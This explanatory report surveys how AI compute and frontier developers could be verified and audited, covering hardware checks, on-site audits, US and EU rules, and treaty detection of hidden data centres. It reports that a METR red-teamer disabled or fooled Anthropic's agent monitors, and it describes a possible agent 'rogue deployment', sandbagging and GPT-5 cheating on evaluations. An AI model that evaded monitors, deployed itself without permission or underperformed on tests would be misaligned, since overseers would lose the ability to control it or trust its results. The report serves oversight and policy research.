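Network taps, devices that copy the data passing through a cable, can capture much more detail. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes putting one on every link between a data centre and the outside world. The taps give the verifier only hashes of the data, and the operator keeps the data itself. Later the verifier can pick some hashes at random and require the operator to load the matching data into a sealed facility, which repeats the calculation and reports whether the operator's account was true.

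Taps at the edge of a data centre make it harder to get the results of secret work out unnoticed, but they don't stop the work itself, as Cankaya and colleagues acknowledge. Taps between the servers would catch more. Seeing everything that chips send one another would require manufacturers to redesign some of the equipment next to the chips.

A verifier could also make large training runs impractical by limiting the connections between groups of chips. Scher and Thiergart give the example of 128 chips with fast links to one another and a very slow link to everything else. If the slow link carried 100 megabits per second, it could handle the text of 62,500 simultaneous conversations at 200 bytes per second each. But to train a trillion-weight model with other groups, the chips would have to exchange an adjustment for every weight. At two bytes per adjustment, sending the full set once would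 take 44 hours, and training takes many thousands of steps.

This check needs no access to the developer's code, and engineers could probably build it with small changes to existing equipment. But its safety margin is shrinking. Methods that need only a hundredth of the usual traffic would cut the average delay per step from 44 hours to 27 minutes. The limit also does little to stop a group of chips from generating attempts for reinforcement learning, since those are text, which takes little traffic to send.

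### Six layers of verification

None of these methods is reliable enough on its own to satisfy a rival state. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides the possible methods into six layers, each of which could in principle verify a whole agreement. The paper draws on 18 expert interviews and earlier research.

| Layer | What the verifier relies on | What has to be true | How soon |
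|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | Signed statements by the chips about their work | The features withstand a state that has physical access to the chips | Years, if insecure chips need replacing |
| Network taps | Copies of the data that chips exchange | Both sides trust the taps, and the traffic is readable | Pilots under way |
| Power meters and other sensors | Physical measurements, plus reruns of declared work | The operator can't falsify the readings, and a trusted cluster exists | A few years |
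| Whistleblower programmes | Staff who report violations | Somebody who knows is willing to speak | Soon |
| Interviews | Staff who reveal violations by accident | The people involved can't all lie convincingly | Soon |
| National intelligence | Spying and intercepted communications | The violator's secrecy is imperfect | Already exists |

Baker and colleagues think the three layers that depend on people are the closest to ready, and say that opponents could probably get round the technical ones until researchers make substantial progress. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) estimates that technical checks on data centres could be possible within a few years of serious effort. These would require special-purpose monitoring hardware and a data centre that both sides had verified. Cankaya's working draft, *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*,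 aims for equipment that technicians could add to existing data centres in weeks or months, and that would cost less than 10% as much as the hardware it monitors, ideally less than 1%.

The argument for several layers assumes that they fail independently. If each independently had a 50% chance of catching a violation, six together would catch 98% of violations. But a government that confined a secret project to a few carefully watched loyalists would weaken whistleblowing, interviews and spying at once. If those three count as a single layer, the figure falls to 94%.

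Small teams may also become more practical. Baker and colleagues counted 287 named contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4 and 1,254 to Google's Gemini, any of whom might have revealed what they knew. They expect teams to shrink as AI takes over more of the engineering, which would make verification depend more on the technical layers.

### Chips that need a licence

The methods so far detect a violation and leave the response to governments, but a chip could also enforce a rule itself. Under "offline licensing", a chip slows down or stops unless its owner regularly loads a new licence, which is a message signed by the regulator. The chip checks the signature itself, so it doesn't need an internet connection. If licences lasted 30 days, 8,000 chips that had disappeared from the registry would be useless within a month, wherever they were.

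*Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (Petrie, 2024) describes a version that manufacturers could deliver as a firmware update. It might be ready within a year for chips that already check that firmware is genuine, refuse to return to older firmware, and have secure memory that keeps its contents when the power is off, all fairly common features. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) makes a similar proposal to discourage smuggling and reduce, though not eliminate, the number of working smuggled chips.

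A licence controls whether a chip runs, but the regulator still has to decide whether to grant its owner one. For export control, proof that the chip is with its approved buyer might be enough. For a safety rule, the regulator would want evidence of what the chip was used for, such as signed records from the chip or a successful rerun of the computation, before renewing the licence.

Whoever signs the licences could also shut down another country's AI industry by withholding them. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any refusal. They also describe a milder arrangement in which a known set of the owner's chips issues the licences while the verifier watches, so the verifier would learn which chips were running but couldn't stop them.

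Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or FlexHEGs, would move more of the checking into the hardware. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) developed the idea for ARIA, a British government research agency. A separate "guarantee processor" would sit beside the AI chip inside a secure enclosure. It could save snapshots of the chip's memory, compare them with the declared work, or control which other chips the AI chip can exchange data with. In some designs, the enclosure destroys the chip if someone tries to open it. The processor's rules are software, so governments could change them without replacing the hardware.

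*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) covers both building the system into new chips and adding equipment to existing ones. Scher and Thiergart estimated in late 2024 that one version for existing chips would take less than two years to design and test. Funding has been modest for a project of this kind. Baker and colleagues list $4.1 million in grants for FlexHEG research in 2024 and expected funding of $2 million to $10 million for hardware-based methods in general in 2025.

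### Hardware made by a rival

A chip's signed statement is only as trustworthy as the chip. Chinese inspectors would have to rely on statements from Nvidia's chips, and American inspectors on statements from Huawei's. Either government might suspect that the manufacturer had built in a way to falsify them. To rule this out, the manufacturer would have to disclose the chip's design, and inspectors would have to take apart a random sample of chips layer by layer to confirm that they matched it.

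Even honest manufacturers can make chips with security flaws. Baker and colleagues cite Intel's count of 55 weaknesses that researchers found in 2024 in the security features of Intel and AMD chips. Manufacturers usually can't repair a flaw in a finished chip, and replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

The verifier would therefore prefer to rerun the work on machines made in its own country. But the developer wrote its code for other chips, which may round numbers differently. One expert told Baker and colleagues that imitating an AI chip fully in software takes about 10,000 times as much computing as using the real one. At that rate, repeating one second of one chip's work would take almost three hours on equivalent hardware. Cankaya's exact reruns suggest that imitating only the rounding may be enough for inference, though the method so far works only on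 Nvidia GPUs.

Cankaya's working draft proposes a design meant to avoid any chip that both sides must trust. Each network tap would contain processors from different supply chains, which would compute the same hashes so the two sides could compare them. In the sealed facility, machines from different makers would repeat the same reruns. A cheating manufacturer would have to corrupt its rival's equipment as well as its own. The two sides would share only simple, software-free parts that inspectors can examine directly. Guards or cameras would watch the equipment.

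A mismatch might come from cheating, a software bug or a stray particle that flipped one bit in memory. The agreement will soon collapse if the verifier treats every mismatch as a violation, but accepting every excuse would do little to deter cheating. The draft calls for trials to measure how often mismatches occur without cheating, and for an agreed procedure that reveals a little more information at each stage until the cause is clear.

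Some of this equipment is now being tested. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* (Amodo, 2026) describes a pilot by Amodo, a British engineering firm, that combines network taps with reruns on one rack of H200s. The startup Lucid Computing has fitted monitoring equipment to racks of H100 servers and lets a government-funded team attack it. The team controls the test plan and publishes its results, including failures. Both projects are far smaller than the clusters of 10,000 or more chips that a safety agreement would need to cover, and Amodo's account gives no detection rates for either.

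## On-site audits of developers and data centres

Monitoring equipment can show what a set of chips computed, but people still have to examine the resulting model, the company that built it and the buildings that hold its weights. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that independent experts do this with access to confidential information. They would check a developer's claims about safety and security, and judge its practices against its own policies, the law and industry best practice. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy adviser, runs the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit that promotes such audits.

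### What an auditor looks at

A standard might forbid the release of any model that can help amateurs make biological weapons. Chip records could show that a developer had trained a model large enough to raise concern. An auditor can read the developer's test results, ask which tests it left out, and repeat a few of the tests it ran.

An auditor can also test a developer's safeguards by attacking them. The *Progress Report* (2026) from METR, a Californian nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, describes how a METR researcher spent weeks inside Anthropic testing the software that monitors the company's AI agents for severe misbehaviour. Acting as a misbehaving agent, the researcher disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort. METR thought current models would find the same attack very hard, because the monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had also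 covered the researcher's notes and brainstorming.

An auditor could check the security of model weights by comparing the list of people allowed to copy them with the log of those who did, and by hiring hackers to try to steal a dummy file of the same size. Much of this work has to happen at the data centre, which often belongs to another company. An audit of Anthropic's physical security, for instance, would need Google's cooperation, because Anthropic rents computing power from Google.

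An auditor with access to a company's internal incident log could find incidents that the company had not reported to regulators before they became public. According to the Institute for Law and AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky*, OpenAI did not report a May 2026 incident involving RubyGems, a software distribution service, and has not said whether it reported a June 2026 breach of an Australian government health portal. The institute thinks legal uncertainty about the reporting duty may be partly to blame.

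Developers use some of their most capable models only internally. In early 2026 METR tested the strongest internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It concluded that AI agents at these companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without anyone's knowledge or permission, but could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation. Testing models only at release would be too late to address this danger, so METR prefers to assess the whole company periodically. Brundage makes a similar case for auditing organisations instead of individual models in *Why AI Needs Independent Auditors, with Miles Brundage* (Rozenshtein and Brundage, 2026).

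### Levels of access

How much an audit can establish depends on what the company lets the auditor see.

| Access | What the auditor can establish | What the auditor still takes on trust |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | Which rules the company has, and whether its records are consistent | That the records are true and complete |
| Interviews | Whether staff know the rules and follow them | That staff speak freely |
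| Queries to the model | How the model responds to the auditor's own tests | That customers and staff use the same model |
| Weights | What the model can do once the auditor has trained away its refusals, and whether the file matches the registered hash | That the company has no other, undeclared model |
| Internal logs | What the company trained, who used it and what went wrong | That the logs cover every machine |

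The kinds of access are most useful together. If a policy requires a manager's approval before anyone turns off a safeguard, the auditor can ask engineers whether they follow it, then search the logs for safeguards that were turned off without approval.

Brundage and colleagues define four "AI Assurance Levels" (AALs), which describe how much confidence an audit deserves. At AAL-1, auditors mostly assess a particular system and rely heavily on what the company tells them. This is the best that current practice achieves, and they recommend it as a minimum for all frontier AI. AAL-2 requires more confidential information and an assessment of the whole company, and they want the leading developers to reach it soon. At AAL-4, an auditor could rule out any deception serious enough to matter, but neither AAL-3 nor AAL-4 is feasible yet. An adversarial state would presumably demand AAL-4, whereas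 an insurer or a customer might accept much less.

A developer that sees an auditor's test questions can train its next model on them, and an auditor who receives the developer's model weights could leak them. *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (MINT Research, 2026) describes a solution that AVERI and Google tried in August 2026. Both sides approved the test program, and hardware attestation was used to confirm what was running. AVERI's encrypted questions and the weights of Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite then went into a sealed enclave at Google, and only AVERI could decrypt and grade the answers. Google DeepMind (2026) calls this the first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class model. The test is good evidence for the method, although Flash-Lite is a small model from an older generation.

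Even an honest test can mislead if the model recognises it as a test and behaves better, or performs worse, than it otherwise would. Access to the model's written reasoning helps auditors detect this. When METR evaluated GPT-5 for OpenAI in 2025, it had another AI read GPT-5's reasoning and concluded that the model was unlikely to be underperforming on purpose (*Progress Report*, 2025). The same review caught many cases of cheating. But this check works only while models write down the reasoning that matters, which METR has so far confirmed only for the leading models of early 2026. Auditors can also read logs of ordinary work inside the company, where the model had less reason to think it was being tested.

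### One audit from start to finish

METR's stay at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026 shows how an audit with deep access can work, though it covered a narrow subject. METR wanted to know how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, and whether the company's August 2026 Risk Report had described the resulting danger correctly. This matters because a developer whose models improve faster than it expects has less time to prepare safeguards.

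Anthropic gave six METR employees company equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts their combined effort as equivalent to that of about two and a half full-time people. The six employees conducted about 15 interviews and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. They also read a private version of the Risk Report.

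The main evidence was an index that combines a model's scores on many benchmarks. METR calculated that Anthropic's scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other defensible methods gave results from 1.1 to 2.9. METR settled on "around twice" and said it would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3. An auditor who wanted to please or embarrass Anthropic could have chosen a different number without making anything up.

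METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's July models posed little risk of catastrophe, but its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that those models had already crossed an early warning threshold. Anthropic's public report had said that AI was not yet speeding up research "by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) points out that the private version was less certain. Its central estimate was just below two, and it added that the true figure might plausibly be higher. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the company's own indicators, but someone who read only the public version would not have known that the figure was so close to two.

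Before publishing, an auditor should let the company correct factual errors but not rewrite the conclusions. METR's handling of Anthropic's previous Risk Report, from February 2026, is a good example. METR (2026) found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer to a staff survey as a "no", and that the survey was too small and too crude to provide much evidence about risk. METR agreed that the risk was very low, but it relied on other evidence and judged Anthropic's own evidence inadequate. Because it expected Anthropic to revise the report, METR published one review of the original text and another that took account of the expected changes, which let readers see what the company had first got wrong.

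The November assessment was harder for outsiders to check. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it removed information that could help other developers move faster. METR could publish its main conclusions, disclose the redactions, and list the important evidence it could and could not discuss. This is much better than undisclosed redaction, but readers still have to rely on METR's judgement of evidence they cannot examine.

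### Who chooses and pays the auditor

That reliance makes the auditor's independence important, and evidence from other industries suggests that companies should not choose and pay their own auditors. The best study comes from Gujarat, India, where industrial plants had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan (2013) randomly chose about half of 473 plants for a new system, in which the researchers assigned the auditors, paid them from a central fund, and sent a second team to repeat some of the measurements.

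Under the old system, auditors tended to report pollution just below the legal limit when the true level was higher. Under the new one, auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied. The plants also cut their pollution, presumably because they could no longer count on auditors to underreport it.

Bond ratings show a similar effect. Standard & Poor's used to charge investors for its ratings, while Moody's charged the companies that issued the bonds and gave them higher ratings. After Standard & Poor's began charging the issuers in 1974, its ratings rose to match Moody's.

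The repeat measurements used in Gujarat would be difficult to copy for AI audits. A second team can measure the same chimney's emissions again, but no agreed instrument exists for measuring a model's safety, and a second team of AI auditors would need the same confidential access as the first. Assigning auditors to companies and paying them from a common fund would be easier. Brundage and colleagues recommend urgently exploring other ways to pay auditors. They also want auditors to disclose their financial ties and wait before taking jobs with companies they have audited. An official body would oversee the auditors, as one has overseen American accounting firms since the Enron scandal.

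METR relies on donations and took no payment from Anthropic, although it accepted free use of Anthropic's models for the work. It still faces pressure because it needs companies to keep giving it access. METR acknowledges in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) that the need for good working relationships affected its four-company study. It gave the companies a way to drop out quietly, objected to redactions only when it had a fairly strong case, and sometimes refrained from making an unflattering claim. A legal right of access would reduce this pressure more than a different funding model would.

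Governments could also conduct the audits themselves. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) argues that because there are only about five frontier developers to cover, government assessors might be faster and more independent than a new industry of private auditors. Brundage and colleagues favour private auditors, partly because they doubt that governments alone will have enough expertise. A sensible compromise would be for the government to choose outside auditors and guarantee their access.

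### What the rules require

As of December 2026, none of the main American measures gives an outside auditor a legal right to enter a frontier developer.

| Measure | Status in December 2026 | Outside scrutiny | Legally binding on developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | In force, and enforceable against frontier developers since August 2026 | The Commission can demand documents and evaluate models | Yes |
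| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Reports to the state, but no required audit | Yes |
| New York's RAISE Act | Due to take effect on 1 January 2027 | Reports to the state, but no required audit | Yes, once in effect |
| White House Accord | Signed in September 2026 | An auditor that the company hires | No |
| June 2026 executive order | Testing framework complete since August | Government tests before release | No |
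| Amodei's proposal | Not yet law | Required audits and evaluators inside developers | No |

The European Union has the strongest powers. Under its AI Act, developers of models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP must test them for dangerous behaviour, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents, and protect the models and the physical equipment they run on. If a company's documents aren't enough to determine whether it complies, the European Commission can evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so. It can demand access to the model, including its source code, through an interface or other technical means. The relevant article doesn't mention visits to offices or data centres, so this power is closer to a right to test a model than to inspect a company. The Act applies to models on the European market, so it may not cover a model that an American company uses only internally.

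Fines under the Act can reach 3% of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €50 billion could be fined up to €1.5 billion.

California's law covers developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations, and its main duties apply only to those with revenue above $500 million. They must publish a safety framework and follow it, report critical incidents within 15 days, and regularly send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. The law forbids false statements about these risks, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. A company must disclose the extent to which it used outside evaluators, but the law doesn't require it to use any. An earlier California bill, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have required yearly audits.

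New York's law is similar, but it gives companies only 72 hours to report an incident and creates an office to oversee them. New York also exempts developers with revenue below $500 million, according to Lawfare. The exemption is a reasonable way to spare start-ups, but a small company with a large investor could rent enough chips to pass 10²⁶ FLOP without being subject to either state's main requirements. By August 2026, three states had passed similar laws and Congress was considering several proposals, according to the advocacy group ARI.

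Of these measures already in operation, only the White House Accord calls for companies to hire auditors. *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (Free Press Journal, 2026) quotes its call for independent assessments of "whether the controls, monitoring, and detection are operating as intended". Each company decides what its controls are intended to do, so a developer could pass with weak controls that worked as designed.

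Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed on 3 December to hire an auditor by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum internal standards for their safety controls by 31 January 2027. They also aim to have an independent board committee meet by the January date to review compliance. The deadline for hiring an auditor is therefore a month before the deadline for having standards to audit against. Stan (2026) writes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that no deadline is specified for the auditors to finish. The cloud providers Amazon and Microsoft are not among the six companies.

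The executive order of 2 June 2026 offers the government an early look at new models. An earlier draft proposed a review period of 90 days, but the administration cut it to 30 after industry objections, according to PPC Land. The threshold for which models to submit is classified (Goryachev, 2026, *The White House AI Framework Is Voluntary*), so outsiders can't tell whether a company has submitted every model it should have. Because the 30 days are counted back from public release, a company could keep a dangerous model for its own use without it ever coming up for review.

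Evaluators who work inside a developer all year would address that problem. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposes a law that would require them, along with risk assessments, testing and audits. Anthropic has adopted the idea voluntarily. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) bars evaluators from holding equity in the company they assess, but Anthropic still chooses them and can redact what they publish. The policy writer Anton Leicht wants a permanent outside presence at every major developer, with access to staff conversations, logs and executives, because the most important decisions may come long before a model is ready for release. Such evaluators could see problems early, but they might also come to think like the developer's staff. Rotating them between companies would help if the companies trusted them not to share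 secrets with competitors.

### Checking the developer's account against chip records

Even an evaluator who works on site can ask only about the projects they know of. Chip records help because they come from someone other than the developer. Suppose a developer tells its auditor that it uses 100,000 H100s and lists every model trained on them, but the chip registry and cloud companies' rental records show 120,000. At 40% of capacity, the other 20,000 chips could complete a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP in 145 days, so the auditor can ask what they are being used for. They may not be in use yet, since chips often wait months between sale and first use, but in that case the developer can show the auditor the 20,000 unused chips.

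If the number of chips matches, the auditor can move on to compute accounting, which checks whether the declared work accounts for the hours the chips ran. If many hours remain unexplained, the auditor can look for undeclared runs in the job logs and power bills, and question the engineers who were on duty.

No chip registry exists yet, but an auditor could start checking a developer's chips without one. Financial auditors write directly to a client's bank to confirm the balance, and an AI auditor could similarly ask Nvidia and the cloud companies to confirm what they have sold or rented to the developer. The developer would have to consent, and the auditor might miss chips the developer bought second-hand or rented through a subsidiary.

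This method is much better at finding large hidden projects than small ones. Retraining an existing model to remove its safeguards, or to improve it at one dangerous task, might take 10²⁴ FLOP or less. That is under 0.1% of the developer's yearly computing, or about seven hours on all 100,000 chips. No auditor could expect the accounts to balance that closely, so the auditor would have to rely on logs, interviews and tests of the models themselves to find a project of that size.

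## International agreements and undeclared data centres

An auditor who finds 20,000 unexplained chips at an American developer can ask the American government to investigate. But under a treaty between the United States and China, either government may itself be hiding chips. It could order a chipmaker to leave them out of the registry, show foreign inspectors only the declared buildings, and imprison anyone who revealed the others. Neither country could simply trust the other's registry, chips or inspectors.

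*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* is a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit. Because the United States and China distrust each other, each would verify compliance separately, using its own intelligence agencies. An international technical body would collect each government's declarations and pass them unfiltered to both countries. Any training run above 10²² FLOP would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site.

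### Three tasks

Koopmanschap and Barten start from the principle that an agreement must control any set of chips large enough to be used to break it. They divide the work into three tasks: keeping monitored chips within the rules, bringing new chips under monitoring, and finding existing chips that nobody has declared.

Koopmanschap and Barten expect monitoring of known and new chips to remain feasible even if an agreement covers small clusters, because both tasks have a drastic fallback. If inspectors can't establish what a monitored data centre is doing, they can cut its power, and if they can't track a factory's output, they can halt production. This assessment covers only technical feasibility, not whether a government would allow these measures.

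No such fallback exists for a data centre that nobody knows about. If all new chips were monitored, inspectors would have to search only for chips that already existed when the agreement began. But the world may have about 60 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2026.

Three of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare have not been mentioned yet: *A Narrow Path* (2025) by Andrea Miotti and colleagues, *Keep the Future Human* (2025) by Anthony Aguirre, and a 2024 study of verification methods by Akash Wasil and colleagues. The table lists some of the main measures and shows which proposals use them.

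| Proposal | Inspectors at declared sites | Short-notice inspections | Tracking of chip production | Satellites | Electricity use | Whistleblowers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draft treaty | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Scher and Thiergart | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| *Verification for International AI Governance* | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Baker and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
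| Wasil and colleagues | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| *A Narrow Path* | Yes | No | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| *Keep the Future Human* | No | No | Yes | No | No | No |

Koopmanschap and Barten found no measures designed to detect hidden data centres in the last two proposals. Only the draft treaty would gather chips into monitored buildings.

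### How small a site satellites can find

Data centres need large cooling systems because their chips turn electricity into heat. Epoch AI's *Methodology* lists cooling equipment, backup generators and electrical substations as the features that distinguish AI data centres in satellite images. Generators and substations also appear at many factories, so Koopmanschap and Barten focus on the cooling equipment.

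A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents draws about 10 megawatts (MW) and fits into a building of roughly 2,000 square metres. At that size, operators typically use rows of cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers. Only 3% of American commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, so a row of them beside a building this small would be unusual. A site with 1,000 H100-equivalents can use the same air-cooled chillers as a hospital or hotel. A site with 100 fits in a 12-metre container with ordinary air-conditioning units.

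The 10 MW limit is based largely on one small study. In 2025, Joshua Clymer published a program that recognises data centres in satellite images. In its test, the program found every data centre above 10 MW and missed all four smaller ones (0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 MW). Four misses are weak evidence for a precise limit, and because the test included no data centres between 3.2 and 10 MW, the true limit could be well below 10 MW. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that they rely on a single analysis, that more effort might reveal smaller sites, and that intelligence agencies may have better methods.

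Searching a whole country for data centres is harder than recognising one in a picture. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* focuses on sites of at least 50 to 100 MW, because smaller ones may occupy existing buildings and have no clear signature. It puts commercial images at about $15 per square kilometre or more, so one set covering China would cost at least $144 million. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* quotes Epoch AI's warning that many sites below 100 MW "could add up to significant levels of AI compute".

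Electricity records can narrow the search. A 10 MW data centre draws power steadily day and night, which few commercial buildings do. But smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines also use power this way, and American officials have identified 137 cryptocurrency mining sites in the United States. The draft treaty suggests that inspectors might visit every aluminium smelter to check that nobody has converted it into a data centre. If the search included data centres as small as 1 MW, there would be too many ordinary buildings to inspect. The method also needs help from the electricity company, and a government hiding a data centre could power it with on-site generators.

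Newer chips will let a site fit more computing capacity into the same power supply. Epoch AI's *CoreWeave Chester VA* estimates 88,000 H100-equivalents at 82 MW, close to the rule of 10,000 per 10 MW. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* projects that the Nebraska site will have 904,000 at 395 MW by late 2028. At that ratio, a 10 MW site would hold about 23,000 H100-equivalents, enough to complete a 10²⁶ FLOP training run in about four months.

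### Hiding a data centre on purpose

These limits assume that nobody is trying to hide the site. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that if a government is trying to, inspectors can't rule out a hidden data centre of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although one at the top of that range would be difficult to hide. They say the range is very uncertain. A cluster of 100,000 could complete a run of 10²⁷ FLOP in about 290 days.

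An undeclared data centre could be hidden on the seabed. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) examines what it would take to train a model there on 100,000 H100s. The chips would need 150 to 200 MW of power and would be housed in 75 to 100 steel capsules of 2 MW each, covering between 1.7 and 9 hectares in total. Submarine cables already carry far more power than that, and the sea would cool the chips.

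Once running, the site would be hard to detect. Even a modest current would spread the heat enough that the sea surface would warm by less than its natural variation. Underwater microphones could pick up the hum of the transformers, but probably only from within 5 to 20 km. They would usually have to be inside the country's territorial waters, which extend 22 km from the coast. Ships and wind farms also hum at the same frequency.

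Repairs are a bigger obstacle to cheating. When Meta trained a model on 16,384 H100s, unexpected faults interrupted training 419 times in 54 days, or about once every three hours. At the same rate per chip, 100,000 chips would have a fault about every half hour. Some faults can be fixed only by unplugging a part and plugging it back in, so the operator would need a lot of spare equipment or frequent visits by ship.

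Construction would also attract attention. Only about 60 ships can lay submarine cables, and perhaps 20 to 30 can lay the power cables required. Ship-tracking data and satellites could show where these ships had been working. Teague and colleagues conclude that a disused mine or an ordinary-looking factory would be a much easier place to hide the chips, because lorries could deliver the equipment and technicians could walk in to repair it.

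Baker and colleagues also suggest using records from suppliers of specialised data-centre parts other than chips to help find undeclared data centres. They suggest checking that declared data centres are not built with hidden rooms for undeclared chips.

### Which thresholds could be enforced

Four of the eight proposals set limits on training, and the highest limit is 1,000 times the lowest. The last two columns assume that a government trains in secret for a year, running its chips at 40% of capacity.

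| Proposal | Monitoring or licensing above | Ban above | H100s needed to reach the ban | Could satellites find them? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draft treaty | 10²² FLOP | 10²⁴ FLOP | 80 | No |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | None given | 10²⁵ FLOP | 800 | Probably not |
| *A Narrow Path* | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10²⁷ FLOP | 80,000 | Yes, unless well hidden |
| *Keep the Future Human* | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10²⁷ FLOP | 80,000 | Yes, unless well hidden |

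A ban on training above 10²⁷ FLOP is the only one of the proposed limits that satellites could do much to enforce against a secret government project. It is easier to enforce because it allows 1,000 times as much training computation as the draft treaty. Inspectors could enforce the lower limits at declared data centres, but they would need informants or intelligence to find a hidden site big enough to break them.

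The draft treaty also requires monitoring of any cluster larger than 16 H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) keeps this threshold. With less precise arithmetic, which roughly doubles their speed, 16 H100s could reach 10²² FLOP in about a week but would need two years to reach 10²⁴. The draft therefore treats smaller clusters as too slow to be dangerous.

The paper doesn't claim that outsiders could find every cluster of 16 H100s. It describes sites with 100,000 chips as easy to find and those with 10,000 as probably easy too, but is unsure about 1,000 and expects difficulty below 100. Each government would search its own territory using sales records, compulsory reporting and the police. The plan is to monitor clusters above 10,000 H100-equivalents from the first day, those above 1,000 by day 10, those above 100 by day 100, and the rest within two years.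 This could work against a company that hides chips from its government, but a limit of 16 H100s gives little protection against a government that hides them itself.

### Why the problem grows

Better algorithms reduce the computation needed to train a model of a given ability. The draft treaty cites a 2024 study estimating that this amount falls by a factor of three each year. If a dangerous model takes 10²⁶ FLOP today, 8,000 H100s could train it in a year. At the estimated rate, about 900 could do so two years from now, and about 100 four years from now. Those 100 chips would fit in a shipping container, whereas 8,000 need a site close to the size that satellites can find.

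Progress could also come in jumps. The same study credited the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with a 7.2-fold saving in computing power, equal to nearly two years of ordinary progress. The average rate may also be out of date. METR found that Anthropic's models have improved about twice as fast since October 2025, so algorithms may be improving faster too, although the finding doesn't separate the effect of better algorithms from that of extra computing power.

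*Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), a brief from the UN's scientific advisers, argues that computing is worth verifying partly because frontier training needs ever more of it. The amount has roughly doubled every six months for a decade, which makes the developer with the most advanced model easier to find each year. But matching an existing model takes less computing each year, so a developer who wants only to do that becomes harder to find.

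Al Ramiah and colleagues would have experts lower the threshold whenever a developer reached a given level of performance with less computation. The rule would then continue to cover the same abilities, but inspectors would have to find ever smaller sites. The draft treaty would instead try to slow the trend by restricting research on better algorithms and more efficient chips. These restrictions would need their own checks, and *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists 28 possible ones, some aimed at secret projects. Research is harder to check than chips in one respect, because a few people with ordinary computers could do some of the work.

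Developers can also divide training among several sites. Scher and Thiergart warn that data centres with around 5,000 chips each could together carry out a large training run. Twenty of them would have as many chips as a single 100,000-chip site, but each would draw about 5 MW, half the limit for satellite detection.

It is unclear how efficiently developers can divide a project among data centres today. In its blog post *China's 1,243-Mile AI Supercomputer*, the data-centre company Introl repeats a claim in Chinese media that a network linking 40 cities is 98% as efficient as a single data centre, but notes that nobody has validated it. The network also uses 55,000 km of optical fibre, which a secret project might struggle to obtain unnoticed. Methods that need only a hundredth of the usual traffic are a greater concern because they could work over ordinary connections. However, dividing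 a project creates more buildings, deliveries and staff that could reveal it.

### Inspections at short notice

Once intelligence or an informant identifies a suspicious building, inspectors have to look inside, which arms-control treaties call a challenge inspection. Under the draft treaty, the host country would have 24 hours to let them in. Officials could watch the site in the meantime and search any vehicle that left, which would make it hard to remove thousands of chips. The operator could still erase the records of what the chips had done, but finding the chips would be enough to prove a violation, because an undeclared cluster of more than 16 H100s would break the agreement regardless of what it had computed.

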